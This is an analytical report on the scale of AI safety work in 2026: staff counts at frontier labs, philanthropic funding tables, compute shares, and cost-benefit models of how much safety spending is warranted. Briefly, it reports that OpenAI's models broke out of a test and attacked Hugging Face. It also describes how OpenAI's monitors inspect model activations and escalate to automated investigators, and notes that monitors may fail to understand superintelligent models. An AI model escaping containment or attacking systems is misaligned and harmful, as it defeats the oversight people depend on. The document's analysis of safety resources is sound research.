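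Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for staff whose work related to safety, which it interpreted broadly. The work could be alignment, security, or stopping a chatbot from feeding a user's delusions. Glass.ai looked at people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

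All the labs that replied said Glass.ai's count was too low, but none gave a figure of its own. Anthropic said all its key teams work on safety and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind described its own as extensive, and xAI didn't reply.

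AI labs that describe safety as everybody's job have a point. An engineer who removes instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data is doing safety work, even if her LinkedIn profile lists only pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model). But outsiders can't verify such a general claim. A lab could settle the matter by publishing how many people spend most of their time on alignment, control or dangerous-capability testing, without naming anyone.

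Glass.ai's count may be inaccurate for superintelligence risk because it misses some people who work on loss of control and includes others whose work has little to do with it. The number of people at these four labs who work mainly on keeping control of advanced AI might therefore be well below 373, even if the labs are right that the total for all kinds of safety work is well above that.

The organisation-by-organisation list included only 40 technical people at Anthropic, about a third of what Glass.ai found six months later. Hiring explains some of the gap. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the company's registration statement, reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At that pace, a team of 40 would have grown to about 65 in six months. Glass.ai's wider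 definition probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, and the analyst also acknowledged that they may have underestimated the fast-growing labs.

A small team can have a large effect. According to Olson, DeepMind had about 4,000 people, but a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the company's work on protein folding. Olson uses this to show how much good publicity a lab can get from a small humanitarian effort, but the team's work also won a Nobel Prize.

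### What to compare the safety staff with

The 373 safety workers make up 3.4% of the 11,000 employees, or about one in 29. The 11,000 includes everyone on the payroll, even lawyers and salespeople, who do not directly make models more capable. The figure is therefore not the ratio of safety research to capability research, although people often quote figures like it that way. If half the employees were researchers and engineers, the safety share would be 6.8%, and if only a quarter were, it would be 13.6%.

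Even those percentages would overstate the share of researchers who work on safety, because Glass.ai's 373 people include policy staff and bug hunters. A comparison that excludes sales staff from the total should also exclude these people from the 373.

The 600 technical safety researchers can also be compared with all AI researchers worldwide. No census exists, but the mailing lists for two surveys give a sense of scale. The AI Impacts list had around 20,000 names, and O'Donovan and colleagues' list must have had roughly 100,000, judging by their response rate.

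| Safety staff | Comparison group | Size of group | Safety staff as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373 at four labs | All employees of those labs | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| 373 at four labs | Research and engineering staff, if half of employees | 5,500 | 6.8% |
| 373 at four labs | Research and engineering staff, if a quarter of employees | 2,750 | 13.6% |
| 600 technical researchers | Authors at six leading AI venues | 20,000 | 3% |
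| 600 technical researchers | AI researchers invited by O'Donovan and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.6% |

The highest share in the table is more than twenty times the lowest. The rows on research and engineering staff are hypothetical, and the last two are rough comparisons, since many of the 600 have never published at a leading venue. The right denominator for judging whether a company neglects safety is probably its own research staff, because those are the people it could reassign. The 0.6% figure is more relevant to the claim that the AI field as a whole neglects the problem, although the 100,000 include many people who work on medical imaging or crop monitoring and have no influence over how anyone builds superintelligence.

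### Whether the gap is widening

If capability staff grow faster than safety staff, the ratio between them gets worse even while the safety field expands. The analyst fitted an exponential curve to the technical list and got growth of 21% a year. A commenter on the work guessed that capability research was growing at 30–40% a year. With capability staff growing at rate c and safety staff at rate s, the number of capability workers per safety worker is multiplied after t years by

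((1 + c) / (1 + s))^t

If the number of capability workers grows by 35% a year, the middle of the commenter's range, and the number of safety workers grows by 21%, the ratio of capability workers to safety workers rises by a factor of (1.35 / 1.21)^5, or about 1.7, in five years. A field that started with 30 capability workers for every safety worker would then have about 52.

The evidence for both growth rates is weak. The commenter noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years. The number of papers therefore grew about 41% a year. OpenAI grew much faster, but its headcount includes staff of every kind. The figure of 30–40% is only a reasonable guess from this evidence.

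The 21% annual growth estimate is probably too low. The analyst assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which overstates the early headcounts and understates growth since then. One person who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, but the entries on the list add up to 56 for that year. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years is 35% a year, the same rate assumed for capability staff. The 30 may have been a stricter count than the 600, in which case the real rate was lower. The analyst's headline totals, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, give 26% a year, although part of that rise came from finding organisations that the first list had missed.

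The next table gives the factor by which the ratio would worsen in five years under each assumption. A value below 1 means safety staff would be catching up.

| Growth of safety staff per year | Capability staff grow 30% | Capability staff grow 35% | Capability staff grow 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (fitted curve) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 26% (headline totals) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 35% (starting from 30 people in 2015) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

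So the claim that safety is falling further behind depends on a growth rate that the analyst's method biases downward. The steep rise in safety's share of conference papers is evidence against it.

The claim is easier to believe about the labs. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, much faster than 35% a year. Its safety staff would have had to grow at the same rate to keep their share of the workforce, and the company has not published figures showing whether they did.

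### Newcomers from training programmes

Many people now enter the field through fellowships, in which they spend a few weeks or months on a research project under a mentor. A late April 2026 review of hiring in AI safety projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, about twice the analyst's 2025 count of the whole field. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for policy work, and the review's best guess was that they train several hundred more.

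Adding these people to the headcount would be a mistake. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If that held for everyone finishing a programme in 2026, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 researchers that year and more than double in size, which seems unlikely. Some programmes are short or remote, and their participants are probably less committed than those at MATS. Some people may also complete more than one fellowship and be counted twice.

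There may also be too few jobs for newcomers. Hiring managers told an interviewer from MATS that they had too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired only newcomers who could already work independently. According to the review, recent advances in AI may be pushing demand further towards senior people. There are plenty of applicants, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of them. Technical research therefore mainly lacks people who can train and direct others, and funding more fellowships would not fix that quickly.

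The shortages outside research are different. Only a few dozen people decide on grants for AI safety, and organisations struggle to hire experienced managers who know the field. Labs also want security skills, which they asked for in nearly half of their vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board, so a lab's growing "safety" workforce may consist partly of people who protect its models from theft.

### Teams closed and staff moved in 2026

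OpenAI reorganised two teams in 2026 in ways that critics took as a retreat from safety. The first was Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

Whether those seven belonged in a count of safety staff is debatable. Platformer describes the team as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) says the team's job was to keep OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values, and calls it the second core safety unit the company had dissolved, after the Superalignment team in 2024. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. The word "alignment" in the team's name probably made the closure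 sound like a bigger loss to research than it was.

Preparedness had a clearer connection to severe risks, since it assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (as cited in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

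OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and in an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

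The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. As Constantin notes, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. By that account, the number of people working on catastrophic risks at OpenAI stayed about the same. But OpenAI may have lost a single group that looked at all the risks together, which matters if, for example, a model's skill at hacking makes it harder to contain in other respects. A shared boss might make up for that if she has enough time for it.

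Departures are a more direct loss. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had left OpenAI: Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who headed research on safeguards, resigned in February. Four or five people are a small fraction of a headcount of hundreds, but the fellowships can't replace researchers this senior.

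Anthropic moved staff into safety work twice. The first move began in April, when its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. These moves were temporary. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer. A LinkedIn search in May would probably have missed all 150 engineers, because few people update their profile for a temporary posting.

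The second move came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, Amodei (2026) argues for laws that would slow the development of the most advanced AI, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. One measure was to move staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also describes the 100 as additional technical employees. At the same time, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January.

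A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but nearly as many as the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found there in March, and a sixth of all the technical researchers on the 2025 list. They were experienced engineers who knew how the company trains its models, so they could presumably start without the mentoring that new fellows need. But some of them will be protecting the company's models from theft, and Mathur doesn't say how many will do that and how many will work on alignment.

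## How much money and computing power go to safety

Philanthropists expected to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. Four technology companies planned to spend about 400 times that amount on data centres and other capital in the same year. But this comparison leaves out what frontier labs spend on their own safety work. Anthropic alone may spend more than a billion dollars a year on computing power for safety. The few percentages that labs have published are shares of different things, and journalists have misreported some of them.

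### What philanthropists give

By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

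These are commitments, and some of them run for years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. If each grant counts in full in the year Coefficient Giving approves it, researchers will spend well below $1 billion in 2026. The category is also broad. It includes Redwood's direct work on loss of control as well as Epoch's work, which helps people understand what is happening in AI but doesn't make any system safer. The largest grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

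Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other main funders alongside Coefficient Giving. Manifund, itself a small funder, describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The table gives its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, with totals added.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
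| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

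Some of this money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. This probably makes little difference, since removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, less than 4%. Overlap between the bigger rows would matter more. Longview and Astralis both direct other people's donations, and neither publishes a breakdown detailed enough to rule out such overlap.

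Guesswork is a bigger problem than double counting. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's $250 million figure for the Foundation is an estimate of its full-year total. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Astralis had raised $60 million of its $100 million by August, and a separate Manifund database lists the Tactical Opportunities Fund at $25 million instead of $40 million. Using $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, last year's $60 million for Longview and the lower figures for the other two reduces the total to about $1.5 billion.

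Outsiders can't check the largest row either. Coefficient Giving's public lists for the two funds that Manifund used showed only $287 million of grants for 2026 and omitted the Resolution grant.

The funders also define their subject differently. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million, compared with the funder's own $351 million, because Manifund combined an AI fund with a more general fund for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's money is for "AI resilience", which includes AI's effects on young people and defence against biological and cyber attacks. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare as well as AI. Research on losing control of advanced AI must therefore receive a good deal less than $1.85 billion, but the exact amount can't be worked out from the bulletin.

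However, the table omits some sources of support, including the budgets of government institutes. It also omits computing power that the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued this at $250 million over five years.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the expected total for 2026, down from 72% in 2025. Moskovitz also provided $29 million, nearly half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and contributed to Lightcone Commons. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest, the field would lose more than half of its philanthropic income. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder, is not an obvious replacement because its wealth depends on the success of a company that safety researchers may need to criticise. Astralis, in contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

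### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety researchers need computing power as well as money. Testing whether a method works on the most capable models requires training and running such models, and AI labs own or rent most of the computing power needed to do that.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Within a year it had disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

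According to these sources, the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published an experiment on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while the sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start.

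Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which one source told Kahn nobody had explained to the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first with most of it in the last year. On that last reading, a team with very little compute in May 2024 was still on schedule. Closing the team made this defence much weaker, because the team could no longer receive the rest.

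The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 total is about 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. The pledge was larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which it may have. Even so, a lab that doubles or triples its compute every year can keep such a promise while the share going to safety falls to almost nothing.

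### What the labs disclosed in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released on 17 September 2026. In the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12%.

The 6% and 12% figures are separate measurements, and both exclude the compute that serves Anthropic's customers. Several news outlets misreported them. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the result as 6–12% of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring", and Scripps News gave a similar account. Monitoring was a separate subject in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists the oversight of AI agents and the allocation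 of compute as two different things to measure. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the company's agents before they carry it out. The 6% may or may not include the compute for this monitor.

A single week is a small sample. If Anthropic was training a large model that week, the safety share would have been lower than usual, and a pause in training would raise it without anyone doing more safety research. Anthropic calls the figures conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. For example, someone who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses hardly any compute. Anthropic itself also decided what counted as safety, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

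OpenAI's most precise figure from 2026 covers only monitoring. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, or roughly every word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute, and the system alerts staff if those investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, so for every $100 of compute a monitored model uses, OpenAI spends about $20 monitoring it.

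This 20% is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. It includes no alignment research, and its share of OpenAI's total compute is unknown because the company didn't say how much inference it monitors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to both alignment research and monitoring, but the quoted remark includes no percentage.

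| Figure | Share of what | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, 2023 pledge) | Compute secured by July 2023, used over four years | Research on controlling superintelligence |
| 6% (Anthropic, July 2026) | Compute for AI research and development | Safety work |
| 12% (Anthropic, July 2026) | Compute for AI-driven research and development | Safety work |
| 20% (OpenAI, August 2026) | The inference compute being monitored | Monitoring |

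The two labs can't be ranked from this table. Monitoring and alignment research also serve different purposes. Monitoring may catch a present-day model that tries to break out of a test, but only if the monitor understands what the model is doing. A monitor might not understand what a superintelligent model is doing, and research on scalable oversight is meant to address that problem.

### What to compare the money with

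The largest figure available for comparison with safety funding is big tech companies' capital spending. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts the plans for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together these total about $740 billion, or $400 for every dollar of philanthropic safety funding. A single lab's spending on compute is a much smaller figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

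Spending on research alone is harder to establish. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. He was answering a complaint that OpenAI had become a difficult place for original research, so he may have defined "foundational" broadly. The last row of the next table is based on a guess that half of Anthropic's bill goes to research.

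| Denominator | Amount | Philanthropic safety funding ($1.85 billion) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies in 2026 | $740 billion | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's compute bill, at the third-quarter rate | $40 billion | 4.6% |
| Anthropic's research compute, if half the bill | $20 billion | 9.3% |

The 0.25% figure fairly supports the claim that companies invest hundreds of times more in AI than donors give to make it safe. It is badly misleading when used, as such ratios sometimes are, to argue that capability research gets hundreds of times more money than safety research. Most of the capital has little to do with making frontier models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses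 many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Data centres also last for years, so one year's investment provides computing power in later years too. And the comparison counts only donors' money as safety spending, although the labs use some of their equipment for their own safety work.

Comparing philanthropic funding with Anthropic's compute bill shows whether outside researchers could afford to independently repeat a lab's experiments at full scale. All the philanthropic funding expected for 2026 would cover that bill for about 17 days. Outsiders therefore have to use smaller models or rely on the labs for access, even if donors give much more.

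As with staff, the fair way to judge whether a lab neglects safety is to compare its safety work with its own research, which neither denominator does. Anthropic's 6% comes closest to this comparison. It means that Anthropic used about $16 worth of research compute for other purposes for every $1 worth used for safety, which is a large imbalance but far smaller than 400 to one.

Philanthropic safety funding rose about 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026 by Manifund's figures, or slightly less if Astralis's missing 2025 grants were included. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, so safety funding roughly doubled relative to it. Safety funding did not gain on the labs' compute spending, which Epoch AI finds is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

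### Anthropic's safety compute and philanthropic funding

If the 6% applied to all of Anthropic's compute, as some of the news reports implied, the company would be spending $2.4 billion a year on compute for safety, or $4.8 billion at 12%. Either sum is more than the total philanthropists expected to give to safety organisations worldwide in 2026.

But the 6% applies only to compute for research and development. Safety compute therefore costs more than $1.85 billion a year only if research and development accounts for more than 77% of the $40 billion annual bill.

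| Share of compute used for research | Research compute | Safety compute at 6% | Relative to philanthropic funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.3 times |
| 66% | $26.4 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.9 times |
| 50% | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.6 times |
| 25% | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.3 times |

The $40 billion is also an annual rate that Anthropic reached only in the third quarter. Epoch AI cites reports of about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion, and 6% of the whole bill would be $1.7 billion, slightly less than the philanthropic total. High prices also inflate the bill. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that Anthropic blamed lower margins in the third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term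 compute.

So Anthropic's safety compute probably costs less than all philanthropic safety funding combined, but perhaps at least half as much. Other labs' safety compute would add to that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research compute went to safety, OpenAI's safety compute would cost another $1.5 billion. Adding up grants could therefore miss half of the resources that go to safety.

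Lab spending and donor spending on safety aren't equivalent. Lab figures for compute exclude salaries, which make up much of an ordinary research nonprofit's spending. Labs also choose projects that help with their own models, and their "safety work" may include preventing misuse. Donors can pay for people who criticise the labs, or for theory that no company expects to use, and more safety compute at Anthropic wouldn't replace that work.

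Better disclosure would narrow the range. To verify slowdowns, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every lab log the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of each job it runs, then publish the totals. In their illustration, a lab that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capability research (the figure in the second row of the table above), while a lab that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. They estimate that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily detect a cut from 66% to 20%, but the error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported.

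## How much safety work would be enough

There is no good estimate of how much safety work would be enough. Prominent researchers have called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but that figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it. An economic model supports spending at least 1% of American GDP every year, but it appears to contain an error, and correcting the error makes the recommended amount depend much more on how large the risk is. The case for doing more safety work than now is stronger than the case for either figure.

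### The neglect argument

People who call superintelligence risk neglected usually argue along these lines:

- Advanced AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.
- More safety work would reduce that risk.
- Present effort is far below the level at which more work would stop being worth its cost.
- So safety work should grow.

The small size of the field doesn't by itself show that too little safety work is being done. Almost nobody works on stopping the Moon from hitting the Earth, for example, and nobody needs to. Counts of papers, staff and money support the case for more work only if there is also reason to think that another researcher or million dollars would achieve something.

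Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make nearly the same argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024). They warn of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI and estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. Because few people have worked on many of the technical problems, they reason, more research may make progress. They say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and that if it can't, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop developers from cutting corners. But research doesn't need to be sure of success to be worth funding. They also argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

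### A third of research budgets

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities. They don't base the fraction on an estimate of the risk or of what research achieves, so the paper doesn't show that a third is better than a fifth or a half.

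The one-third target would also cover much more than work on loss of control. The proposal's list of research problems has nine headings, including robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to reduce bias and reflect the values of different populations. A company could therefore meet the target with very little work on superintelligence. Anthropic reportedly uses 6% of its research compute for safety. That share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third, though Anthropic may define safety more narrowly than the proposal does.

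A lab that wanted to use a third of its research compute for safety would have to take the compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, so safety gets about 9% of the research compute. Taking all the extra compute from capability research would cut capability research to about 37% of the lab's total compute and raise safety to 18%. Taking it all from customers would raise safety to 25% and cut the customers' share to 25%.

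Taking compute from capability research may slow that research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so cutting its share of the total from 50% to 37% would slow it by only about 14%. If all of that compute came from customers instead, they would lose 44% of theirs. But slower research also delays better models and the release of the chips used for research. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they could use most of those chips once released, and that taking it from capability research sacrifices less if they couldn't, or if the lab already spends most of its compute on research.

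Gan also calculates that if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the extra safety research could lower that chance to 51%, with customers giving up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have had during the dangerous period. A starting chance of 25% would fall to 14%. A moderate sacrifice could therefore make a large difference if safety research reduces danger about as quickly as the model assumes, but nobody has measured how quickly it does.

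### Jones's calculation

Economists have a standard way to value a lower risk of death. US agencies put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, multiplies this by the reduction in risk:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this one-time sum comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person (Jones gives 5%). For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

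The calculation counts only people alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophes. They think this is a better basis for policy than longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. Their reason is that one prominent longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and no democracy could adopt it.

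However, $100,000 is only worth paying if the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which the risk depends on spending, x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction with no safety spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the danger arrives after ten years. Under these assumptions, people should keep spending on safety until another dollar is worth more to them as ordinary consumption.

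| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

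The best amount to spend on safety work is highest when spending is moderately effective. If spending is ineffective, more of it adds little safety, and if it is very effective, less is enough.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33% of them, either because the risk was tiny or because spending reduced it too little. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was probably at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

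These percentages appear to be much too high, because they don't fit the example Jones started with. In the baseline, Americans spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, about $134,000 per person at present incomes, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the supposedly best plan costs four times as much as it gains. Jones seems to have mixed up the units. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but the model's unit of time is a ten-year period, and the equations treat the 180 years as 180 periods. This overstates the value of lives tenfold relative to the cost of protecting them.

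With matching units, the same equations give a best spending level of zero in the baseline, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The model can therefore support enormous spending, but only for people who think the risk is several times larger than Jones assumed. Jones kept the conclusion about 1% of GDP when the paper became a book chapter.

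A rougher calculation in the same paper is more reliable. Jones guesses that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. The best total to spend is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of a year's GDP. Jones treats this as an annual amount, but when the units match, it is the total for all ten years, or about $56 billion a year. That is still about 30 times what philanthropists expected to give in 2026.

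The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about the first few billion dollars. Jones's full model starts from the effect of spending about $31 trillion and assumes that returns fall off slowly, so the first billion achieves hardly more than the thousandth billion. Real funders try to pay for the best projects first, so the first billion should achieve a good deal more.

An extra $1 billion for safety work is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million, because the lives of about 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the money would have to remove about one part in 34,000 of it. That seems a small reduction to expect from a field of this size, though nobody can measure whether a particular $1 billion would achieve it. The calculation supports expanding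 safety work now more strongly than it supports spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Whether resilience is more neglected

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still think additional money should go to something other than alignment research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organisations than by the technology. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, "of which alignment is only one part", and they call resilience the most neglected. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand failures and attacks that weren't prevented, such as a hospital's ability to keep treating patients while its computers are down.

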